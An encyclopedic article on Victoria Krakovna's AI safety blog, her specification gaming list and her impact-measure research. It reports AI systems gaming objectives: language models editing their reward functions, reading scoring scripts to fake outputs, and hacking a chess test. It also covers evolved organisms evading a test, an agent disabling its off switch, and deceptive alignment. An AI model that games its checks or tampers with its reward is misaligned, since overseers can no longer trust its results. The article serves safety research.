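# Victoria Krakovna's blog and its list of specification gaming examples

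## The blog, its author and its reports on the field

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm their makers didn't intend. She also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. AI Impacts, in its *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, gives her title as senior research scientist and treats her opinions as her own rather than DeepMind's. Her blog, also a personal project, holds essays on AI risk, conference notes, reading lists and posts on personal productivity. She was writing it by early 2016, for some years under the name Deep Safety. Its best-known item is a public list she started in April 2018 of AI systems that satisfied their objective as written without achieving its purpose.

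A few terms recur throughout her work. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a kitchen. A *reward function* is the rule that scores the agent's behavior. Most of her technical writing assumes reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Training* means repeating that loop, often millions of times. The designer writes the reward function but not the behavior, and may learn what the function actually rewards only by watching the agent.

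*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, frames it as the question of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) retells an example of how this can fail. A household robot must predict whether its owner will want coffee. It could wake the owner early in the morning, which would make the prediction easier and raise the robot's score but deprive the owner of sleep. The same vocabulary applies to chatbots, because developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. Krakovna remarked in a LessWrong comment that this step gives the models agent-like incentives.

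### What the blog publishes, and where else it appears

Krakovna copies many of her posts to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI risk, and the technical ones often appear on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers. Her LessWrong profile shows 20 posts between September 2018 and April 2024. Four of them link to her blog and three to Medium, where DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog in September 2018. Several posts without a link to her blog also came from it. The Future of Life Institute republished some of her other posts.

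The blog had readers outside the alignment community fairly early on. In November 2018, an engineer at MIT pointed a mailing list on system safety to both the blog and the list of examples (Schaefer 2018, *AI and safety*). Since then, Krakovna's technical writing has largely moved elsewhere. The blog's last post on AI safety dates from December 2023, and her later profile lists newer work, including a LessWrong post on testing Google's Gemini models for scheming.

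For newcomers, the most useful part of the blog was long its reading list. Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, splits the motivating material in two, with journalism and illustrated explainers for a popular audience and talks and essays for a more technical one. Research papers come next, in groups according to the problem they address:

- value learning, or how a system can work out what people want;
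- reward gaming, or how agents exploit a faulty score;
- interruptibility, or how to build an agent that lets people switch it off;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system with limited human feedback.

Krakovna left out adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to make a model err), interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and two other topics because she considered them less neglected. The list therefore reflects where she thought more attention was needed and does not show how work is distributed across the whole field.

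The copy dated 2016 includes papers from 2017, so Krakovna revised it after that date. An October 2017 edition, *Introductory resources on AI safety research* (2017), points to a newer page called AI Safety Resources. She may no longer be maintaining that page. In late 2022, after a survey had omitted her list, she asked how useful it would be to keep maintaining it. Newcomers now have alternatives such as AISafety.com, whose maintainers promise in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* to keep their recommendations current.

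Her research overviews explain how the pieces of the field fit together. The main one on the blog is "Paradigms of AI alignment", from June 2022. *Lessons from Victoria Krakovna*, a third-party collection of quotations, includes the overview's definition of alignment as "getting AI systems to do what we want them to do". The overview separates the components of alignment (specifying the right objective, and having the system carry that objective into new situations) from enablers, which make the components easier to get right. One enabler is interpretability, which the reading list had skipped.

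Besides AI research, Krakovna writes about habits, reflection and decision-making in the style of the rationality community and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. The latest example is a 2026 LessWrong post, listed on her profile as "Using AI to analyze life patterns", which describes a way to make use of years of old notes. She photographed handwritten worksheets, asked an AI model to transcribe them and flag illegible words instead of guessing, and corrected the result. The model then built tables with a row for each year and a summary of the answers to each question. It also redrew her diagrams, which use arrows to show which problems contribute to others, so that she could look for feedback loops that lasted for years. In a separate conversation, she had an AI model search the notes for approaches that had worked but that she had since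 dropped. She used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable, found that Fable compressed its findings too much, and published her prompts in an appendix.

### The Future of Life Institute and its conferences

Several organizations concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, existed before the institute. Krakovna surveyed them in *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, slides from her time at Harvard that covered the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, among others. When she introduced the new institute in June 2014, she described it as more focused on outreach and less on research than those two. It had a strong base of volunteers, and its location let it approach researchers at Harvard and MIT directly.

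The launch had taken place in late May. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) lists a panel with the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek, chaired by the actor Alan Alda. The other founders were Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded CSER. According to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*, volunteers ran the institute in its early days and Krakovna coordinated them. She now sits on its board.

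The institute's first conference met in Puerto Rico on January 2–5, 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, says its purpose was to identify promising research directions. The organizers announced the meeting only after it was over, as *Slides online from The Future of AI* recounts, and participants spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Krakovna, in *AI Risk Why and How*, reports that by March 2015 about 300 applicants had asked the institute for a total of $100 million in research grants. In July it funded 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight.

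Those teams had results to discuss by the next conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, which opened with a two-day workshop for grant recipients. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) groups their work by question. One question was how an AI system can recognize that it is in an unfamiliar setting. Thomas Dietterich proposed a second algorithm to monitor the first and detect when it was extrapolating. Fuxin Li advised never extrapolating, and Brian Ziebart wanted the system to assume the worst case consistent with its past observations. These researchers disagreed about the solution, but they already accepted that the problem was worth solving, which could not be assumed at a general machine learning conference of the time.

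### Safety at the machine learning conferences

In December 2015 Krakovna helped organize a symposium on the social impact of machine learning at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in the field. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) describes the debate there. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had previously compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and at the symposium he changed the comparison to Alpha Centauri. He argued that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan replied that if we are completely uncertain about what happens after five years, we can't rule out general AI within twenty. Ng did agree that someone should be working on long-term safety, though it was not for him. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought that the press made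 the risks look imminent, while the research problems got too little thought.

A year later, in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety, two from the main conference and four from workshops. Most concerned inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's reward function from the person's behavior. She was pleased with the amount of safety material but wanted more variety.

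By 2019 AI safety had its own workshop at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, and Krakovna was a co-organizer. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples and only 5 about long-term safety or value alignment. Safety had become an accepted topic faster than its long-term problems had. These figures come from an organizer's notes, and the paper counts depend on who chose to submit, but an organizer trying to exaggerate interest in long-term safety is unlikely to have published a count of 5 in 35.

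Panelists at the workshop agreed that near-term and long-term safety problems are often similar, but the discussion also included a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones. Krakovna had written two relevant posts in 2018.

### Two posts on research strategy

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) responds to a complaint she often heard from machine learning researchers, that worrying about superintelligence distracts from real problems such as algorithmic bias. She sees funding for the two efforts as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because donors who care about advanced AI would not otherwise pay for work on current systems. Her own institute had also given some of its first grants to current issues. She argues that the long-term field was too small to drain talent from other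 work, and that the two kinds of problem tend to attract different people. She concedes that superintelligence does distract from current problems in the media, where coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to stop discussing superintelligence altogether. She concludes that people who care about current systems and people who care about future ones are natural allies.

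The alliance has been slow to form. Häggström (2024) discusses a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other", and finds it exaggerated but truer than one might wish. From the long-term side, *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline* objects that safety research is short of money, staff and political attention, and that without a huge infusion of all three it is safer to put existential risk first. Krakovna's funding argument was about private donors in 2018, and it seems right for them. It is weaker for a company's safety team or a legislature, where one budget or one calendar has to cover both kinds of work. The institute treated the question as open. The program for its January 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, where Krakovna chaired the technical safety sessions, includes a debate on "synergies vs. tradeoffs"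 between the two kinds of work (Gronlund, 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*).

Her other post, *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, came out of a session she ran in London in 2018 with Jan Leike, then a colleague at DeepMind. The machine learning approach focuses on problems that are likely to arise in advanced AI and that researchers can already investigate in current systems. The foundations approach instead starts from superintelligent AI and works from first principles.

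The objection under discussion comes from *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, which draws an analogy with New York in the 1890s. The city had over a hundred thousand horses, and a sensible planner would have worked on removing the manure. Then the automobile made manure irrelevant and brought new problems, such as exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. AI might change as thoroughly, which would leave today's safety research solving the wrong problems, or the right ones with tools that no longer fit. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* lists features of current machine learning that could disappear, including reinforcement learning itself, and predicts that most will be obsolete within decades.

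Krakovna answers that someone in the carriage era could have invented brakes, seat belts and stop lights, which would all have been useful for cars. Leike added that one could have imagined super-fast horses and planned roads without pedestrians. Some worries would have come to nothing, such as the effect of high speed on the human body, but she thinks that is a reasonable consequence of starting early. The essay uses stop lights to make the opposite point, as a safety measure that looks nothing like what people did about horse collisions. The two points can both be true, because the essay is about the solutions people actually had, while Krakovna is asking what they could have come up with if they had been looking ahead.

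She and Leike then scored each assumption on the essay's list from 1 to 10, once for how much safety work relies on it and once for how likely it is to hold for general AI. She described the scores as quick intuitive judgments. The two relied strongly on reinforcement learning and would have been very surprised if general AI did not use it. The only assumption they relied on strongly but did not strongly expect to hold was that agents choose from a discrete set of actions. They thought that much other work concerns the design of good objectives and would still apply if the systems learned differently.

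Language models have since provided a partial test of this exercise. Discrete actions remain, since a language model picks each word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Reinforcement learning is still used too, but as a later stage of training, after a model has learned to predict text. That shift limited some results, which is a modest case of what the essay warned about. When a critic questioned a 2023 post by Krakovna on power-seeking, the tendency of agents to gain resources or avoid shutdown, she replied that the post assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to apply to language models.

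The rest of the London session dealt with specification problems, which arise because any written objective is a proxy for what the designer wants. One response is to keep people involved. In reward modeling, for example, the system learns a reward function from human feedback and then trains on it. This approach is general and may catch problems nobody foresaw, but it is hard to tell when the system has had enough human data of the right kind. The other response is to study one failure at a time, as Krakovna did in her work on side effects. She and Leike thought the two approaches were complementary, since solutions to particular problems give the learning process a better starting point.

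## The list of specification gaming examples

By 2018 researchers had documented many real cases of the specification problems that Krakovna and Leike discussed in London, but the records were scattered. The writer Gwern Branwen kept a collection on his website, and Catherine Olsson kept another. Alex Irpan described several cases in an essay on why reinforcement learning is hard. Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered anecdotes from evolutionary computation, in which programs or designs improve through repeated mutation and selection. On April 2 of that year, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) combined these sources in one spreadsheet and linked to a form where anyone could submit another case.

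A third-party copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, shows roughly how much each source supplied. It has 62 entries, none newer than 2021. Its credit column lists Lehman's paper for 12 entries, Branwen for 10, and Irpan and Olsson for two each. Many others came from individuals, including Leike and Ramana Kumar, another DeepMind colleague. The oldest cases involve Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a fleet-building game two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, such as by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships.

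### From anecdote to entry

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective but not its purpose. Krakovna calls the category "somewhat vague" and includes only behavior that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. In one clear example, simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved for speed in 1994 grew very tall and fell over, which produced a high velocity but no useful way of getting around.

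Other entries are harder to judge. A simulated skeleton learned to hop and dive instead of running, which is a hack only if its designers wanted a human-like gait. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post for DeepMind's research blog, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues put hacks on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They write that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The difference depends on what the designer wanted, so an entry has to record that too.

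The early entries described each example in free text. Later ones have separate columns for the intended goal, the behavior and the misspecified goal, which is the objective the system actually optimized. In the version of the blog post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew for helping to write the more structured descriptions. Vamplew had contributed an example of his own, in which a robot was rewarded for staying on a path. The robot could only go forward or turn, but it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns.

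A later copy of the list, under the misleading title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, uses the new columns. Three of its entries, slightly reworded, look like this:

| Entry | Intended goal | Behavior | Misspecified goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race (2016) | Finish the race as fast as possible | The boat circles and hits the same reward blocks again and again | Hit the reward blocks along the track |
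| Lego stacking (2017) | Put a red block on top of a blue one | The agent flips the red block over | Maximize the height of the red block's bottom face |
| ROUGE summarization (2017) | Write good summaries | The model writes gibberish | Maximize the ROUGE score |

The boat race comes from OpenAI, whose researchers trained an agent on the game Coast Runners. The blocks along the track were an example of reward shaping, in which a designer adds small rewards on the way to a distant goal so that the agent learns faster. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) for how much progress it represents, and a move from s to s′ adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future reward. If γ is 1, the gains and losses over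 a lap that ends where it began cancel out. The blocks in Coast Runners added reward on every lap with no matching losses, so the agent scored more by circling than by finishing the race. A bicycle simulation from 1998 had the same flaw. The agent gained reward for approaching a goal, lost none for moving away, and learned to ride around the goal in a stable loop.

In the Lego task, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot arm wasn't touching it. Turning the block upside down raises that face and is much easier than lifting the block and placing it. Krakovna and colleagues give two conditions, both obvious in hindsight, that a fuller specification would need: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

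ROUGE, the score in the summarization case, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. This is a reasonable way to compare ordinary summaries, but a model trained only to raise the score can learn to match phrases without producing readable sentences.

Some of the later language model entries fit Krakovna's test less well. Two concern Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and, in the other entry, insisted that a film already in cinemas hadn't come out yet. The copy lists the misspecified goal as outputting the most likely next word. A threat may well be a likely continuation of a hostile conversation, so the definition arguably applies, but it is hard to identify a hack.

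### Growth, press and the 2019 retrospective

The list had 30 examples when Krakovna published it, and another 20 had come in through the form by December 2019. DeepMind's post put the total at around 60 in April 2020. The copy with the new columns, which includes cases from 2023, has 69. Longterm Wiki's summary mentions hundreds of examples, which looks like an error. The mix of examples has changed more than the number, with language model cases rising from one in the older copy to seven in the newer one.

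The list drew press coverage in November 2018, after the game developer Jim Crawford and others shared it on Twitter. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* retells several of the game cases, including a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game just before it lost. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) compares the behavior to science fiction in which robots take their laws too literally. Boing Boing called the list "incredibly fun-to-read" and highlighted a classifier meant to detect poisonous mushrooms. Its training images had alternated between edible and poisonous, and it learned the order instead of how to tell the mushrooms apart. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* on the Alignment Forum, the attention brought in a number of new submissions.

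In a retrospective on LessWrong in December 2019, Krakovna estimated that she had spent about 10 hours on the list. She gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarized the cases, and described her own part as putting them in a common format, tidying some summaries and deciding what qualified. She thought that people used the list because it was fun to read, and concluded that outreach tools for AI safety are more effective when people enjoy them. One reader replied that before he had the list, he used to invent examples when explaining AI risk and couldn't be sure that anything like them had happened.

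Krakovna mainly used the list to answer a common reaction to single examples, that the designer could just close the loophole. She found this harder to maintain when faced with 50 examples, since a loophole that looks obvious in hindsight evidently wasn't obvious beforehand. The list also includes a case in which a researcher did close the loophole. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and "play dead" in it. When he randomized the test's inputs to prevent this, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

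This is a good argument against relying on patches alone. It is a weaker argument that patching fails, because the list mostly leaves out what happened after somebody fixed a loophole.

The term "specification gaming" is used more widely than the spreadsheet. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains it to policymakers. Recent technical papers tend to cite DeepMind's 2020 post. On LessWrong, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a post about Lehman's paper, now directs readers to Krakovna's list, and new posts were still linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* in July 2026.

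### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Krakovna also used the examples in her research to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer has written the wrong reward function, as in the boat race. In reward tampering, the agent exploits how the reward function is implemented or the fact that it is part of the environment. Her example was an agent that learned to play the Atari game Q*bert and found a bug. After the first level, the game failed to advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

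DeepMind's post, published four months later, distinguishes specification gaming from reward tampering differently. It treats software bugs as another source of specification gaming, because the designer assumed something false about the environment. Reward tampering there means changing the objective itself, wherever it is stored, including the preferences in a user's head. In the post's hypothetical example, a traffic-routing system rewarded for satisfying its users could either give them good directions or nudge them toward destinations that are easier to reach. Both would raise the reward, but the nudging changes what people want. Under this narrower definition of tampering, the Q*bert agent wasn't tampering.

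One entry fits awkwardly under either sense of specification gaming. OpenAI researchers were training a text generator on human feedback when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. The flipped reward alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped a penalty term, and the model learned to write fluent text with negative sentiment. The implementation was faulty, but the model did nothing to exploit the fault beyond maximizing the reward it received.

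Krakovna added in 2019 that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, the route by which the reward reaches it. She thought this was probably because agents of the time had too few actions available. Her list already included a close case, in which a program changed the standard used to score it but not the score itself. GenProg, which repairs software by mutation and selection, was scored by comparing the repaired software's output to a file of correct answers. It deleted the file and made the software output nothing, which counted as a match.

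Language models that can edit files have since made the remark out of date. *Honesty to Subterfuge* describes earlier experiments in which models trained on a series of gameable tasks later edited their own reward function. These results fit Krakovna's explanation, since the models had far more actions available than an Atari agent. The experimenters had built the environments to be gameable, so the results show that models can tamper with their reward but are little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. In the paper's own experiments, GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both gamed specifications without that training, just by reflecting on repeated attempts at a task.

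### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2019) match specification problems to four previously described variants of the law. They write U* for the true objective and U for its proxy, such as a reward function.

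- Regressional: choosing the highest U also selects for the error in U. For instance, an employer who hires the top scorer on a noisy test is partly selecting for luck.
- Extremal: maximizing U takes the agent into territory where U and U* no longer go together. In the boat race, following the track is a local maximum of the reward, and circling is the global maximum.
- Causal: the agent changes U by a route that bypasses U*. In Rocks & Diamonds, a small test environment, the agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can alter the reward function so that rocks count too.
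- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal uses U to pursue that goal. The post's example is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves as its trainers want only because this serves some other objective.

The post then places these variants along a chain of five specifications: the designer's ideal, the best reward function that the chosen formalism can express, the reward function the designer actually writes, the code that runs, and the objective that the agent's behavior reveals. Regressional problems arise at the first link, when a designer picks a formalism too simple to express the ideal. Specification gaming arises at the second link and reward tampering at the third. Side effects, meaning unwanted changes to the environment that the task didn't require, also belong at the second link, because the reward function doesn't account for something the designer cares about.

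The mapping is most useful for choosing a remedy. If the proxy is at fault, the designer can make the agent take the proxy less literally, for example by making the agent uncertain about the reward in unfamiliar situations. This does little against an agent that can overwrite the reward. For tampering, Krakovna and Kumar suggest changing the causal structure so that the agent has no incentive to interfere. They are unsure about parts of the mapping. A badly chosen formalism might also cause extremal problems, and an adversary can exploit a gap almost anywhere between the ideal and the code.

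### How often it happens

The list doesn't show how common specification gaming is, because people submit only cases in which a system did something odd, not the runs in which it worked as intended. DeepMind's post calls such behaviors common, which may be true, but 60 examples from several decades can't establish it.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured rates directly. Reasoning models are language models that learn, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The study put models, most of them from 2025, in eight settings where an unintended action would score well:

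- In two coding settings, one easy and one hard, a test expects a wrong answer, and the model games the task if its program passes every test anyway.
- In a data entry task, one of the articles to summarize is an empty file, and the scoring script checks only the format of the summaries.
- A sales agent is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and its only valid sale is worth about $30,000.
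- A customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and the study checks whether it withholds the link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones.
- An email assistant decides whether its user should see a message recommending a rival assistant.
- Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong answer or for a misaligned action.

Every leading model the study tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. To find out what drives the behavior, the study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, it rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones. Part of the rise may reflect greater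 ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the data entry task to game it.

Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both settings gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlap. Explicitly telling models not to use the relevant exploit reduced gaming in nearly all of them, bringing the rate close to zero in the sales task but making much less difference in coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real developers can't write such precise instructions because they won't know every exploit in advance. Krakovna makes the same argument about loopholes, and the study adds measurements to support it.

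The exact rates should be treated with some caution. The default sales prompt makes the quota the agent's "top priority" and tells it only to "avoid" discounts above 10%, so a model that logs a heavily discounted sale may have read its instructions reasonably. In the customer service and email settings, the study counts the difference between two conditions and sets negative differences to zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate. Neither problem explains why reinforcement learning raised the rate in all four pairs.

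These models also bear on an old objection to the word "gaming". In one of the first comments on Krakovna's post, preserved on Longterm Wiki, a reader objected that the word suggests a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. The reader has a point about most of the list. The boat agent, for example, received a score but no information about what a race is for. DeepMind's post accordingly attributes the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm. It adds that when researchers use a game only to test algorithms, exploiting a loophole is a perfectly good solution.

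The word "gaming" is less of a metaphor for language models. In one data entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the article was missing, read the scoring script and made up a summary in the right format. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told models to beat a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the test unprompted, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after learning that normal play wouldn't work. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model increasingly favored hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on. None of this proves intent in the human sense, but unlike the boat, these models had instructions they could have followed.

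Stronger models do better on at least one measure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a set of visible tests for single features and a hidden set that combined the same features. They define reward hacking, a common synonym for specification gaming, as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the program. One of the worst cases, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, is clearly a hack. Much of the rest could be ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. Krakovna's test would exclude such failures, and they would also explain why weaker models have larger gaps. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning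 makes deliberate exploits more frequent.

In a 2023 review of the evidence on existential risk from AI, Rose Hadshar found strong evidence that specification gaming occurs, but not that it reaches a catastrophic extreme. Most examples on the list come from games and simulations in which the worst outcome was a wasted experiment, and the 2026 studies also used contained tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite more worrying evidence from 2025 experiments, in which rewarding specification gaming during training made models more likely to sabotage code and oversight in other settings.

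## Formal work on side effects, optimization and power-seeking

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked for a single penalty that would cover side effects without listing them. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room as fast as possible will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains lamps and rugs, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. The idea is also relevant to larger risks. AXRP (2021), a podcast on which Krakovna discussed this research, gives the example of an AI system that takes control of the power supply or the world's computers to achieve its objective.

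### Relative reachability

The proposed penalty is an impact measure, which means that it depends on how much the agent changes its environment. It compares the current state of the world with a reference state, the baseline. At every step the agent receives

r − β · d

where r is the task reward, d is the deviation from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Some earlier methods based d on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so the agent gets the maximum penalty and loses nothing more by breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach:

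d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which in the simplest case is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take more steps to reach. Because of the max, only losses of reachability count, and a gain for one state can't cancel a loss for another.

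Suppose the agent can be on the left or the right of a room, and a vase can be intact or broken, giving four states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Walking across the room adds no penalty, since the agent can walk back. If the penalty is multiplied by β and applied once, and a detour around the vase reduces the reward by 0.2, the agent takes the detour when 0.5β is more than 0.2, which means β is above 0.4.

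The penalty should not stop the agent from doing its job. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid. If breaking the eggs also has a deviation of 0.5 and the omelette is worth 10, the agent still makes the omelette as long as β is below 20.

The measure increases with each broken vase, but by less each time. Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, in which breaking one removes half of the states. By the same arithmetic, breaking both removes three quarters, and in a room with many vases the tenth adds less than 0.001. This happens because the average treats all states as equally important. The paper suggests weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but that would bring back some of the human input the method was meant to avoid.

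### Three baselines

The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the *starting state*, which is the most obvious choice, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people cause, so it has an incentive to prevent them. In the paper's Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent can't restore the starting state once the customer eats the dish, so it takes the dish off the belt first.

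The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefits of its own task. In the Vase environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

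The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, at the same time as it receives any reward for that change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. The example's threshold of 0.4 applies in this case. However, the simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow from both the current state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more.

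They tested the options in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. In the third, Box, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to a place where it can still be moved. Both pushes make the exact starting state unreachable. The table gives the results for the discounted versions, and "unreachability" refers to the older measure.

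| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Mostly passes | Passes | Fails |
| Unreachability, starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Unreachability, inaction | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Unreachability, stepwise | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Passes | Fails | Passes |
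| Relative reachability, stepwise | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Attainable utility, a related measure by Alex Turner and colleagues, also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. It replaces states with a set of reward functions and penalizes any change in how well the agent could do on them, including improvements.

The agent without a penalty did well in Sushi and Vase, so these two environments mainly test whether a penalty creates new problems. Only Box shows a penalty preventing harm. The experimenters chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a performance function hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a function for the real world could use it as the reward and wouldn't need an impact measure.

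Another test gave the agent a way to disable its off switch. With a relative reachability penalty and the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability. It left the switch alone when the penalty counted all changes, but such a penalty can also discourage improvements that people want.

### Why the wanted properties conflict

By 2020 many researchers considered the stepwise baseline the best choice. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), posted under her forum name Vika, Krakovna argues that this baseline has a basic flaw even with rollouts. In her example, an agent drives along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. It has to accelerate to get anywhere, and from then on doing nothing means running the light and hitting the pedestrian. The rollout predicts this, so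 the agent is penalized for accelerating, but the penalty is the same whether or not it stops later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, and braking would count as a deviation.

Braking is a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own acceleration. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the kind that people want. Whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task. An agent told to rescue a vase should not undo the rescue, but an agent that opens a door to go to the store should close it after leaving.

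Krakovna's solution is to return to the plain inaction baseline and use the task reward to keep the agent from undoing the task. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, not just once for lifting it, it no longer benefits from putting the vase back. The designer has to specify more, but only about what the agent should do, which is easier to specify than everything it should avoid. Where such a reward isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

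The replies raised a problem that no baseline solves. Stuart Armstrong thought the example showed that the agent needs some understanding of what things mean, because a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon that flies away is not. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should capture this difference, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman asked whether she expected to capture how people value humans, cats and pigeons just by counting lost options. She agreed that impact measures probably need some such knowledge, but hoped that agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner considered ordinary side effects secondary to preventing catastrophic power-seeking. He also noted that a vase on the other side of the planet would never appear in the agent's calculations.

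Another commenter wondered whether the baseline should represent what ought to happen. Krakovna replied that it only represents what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause.

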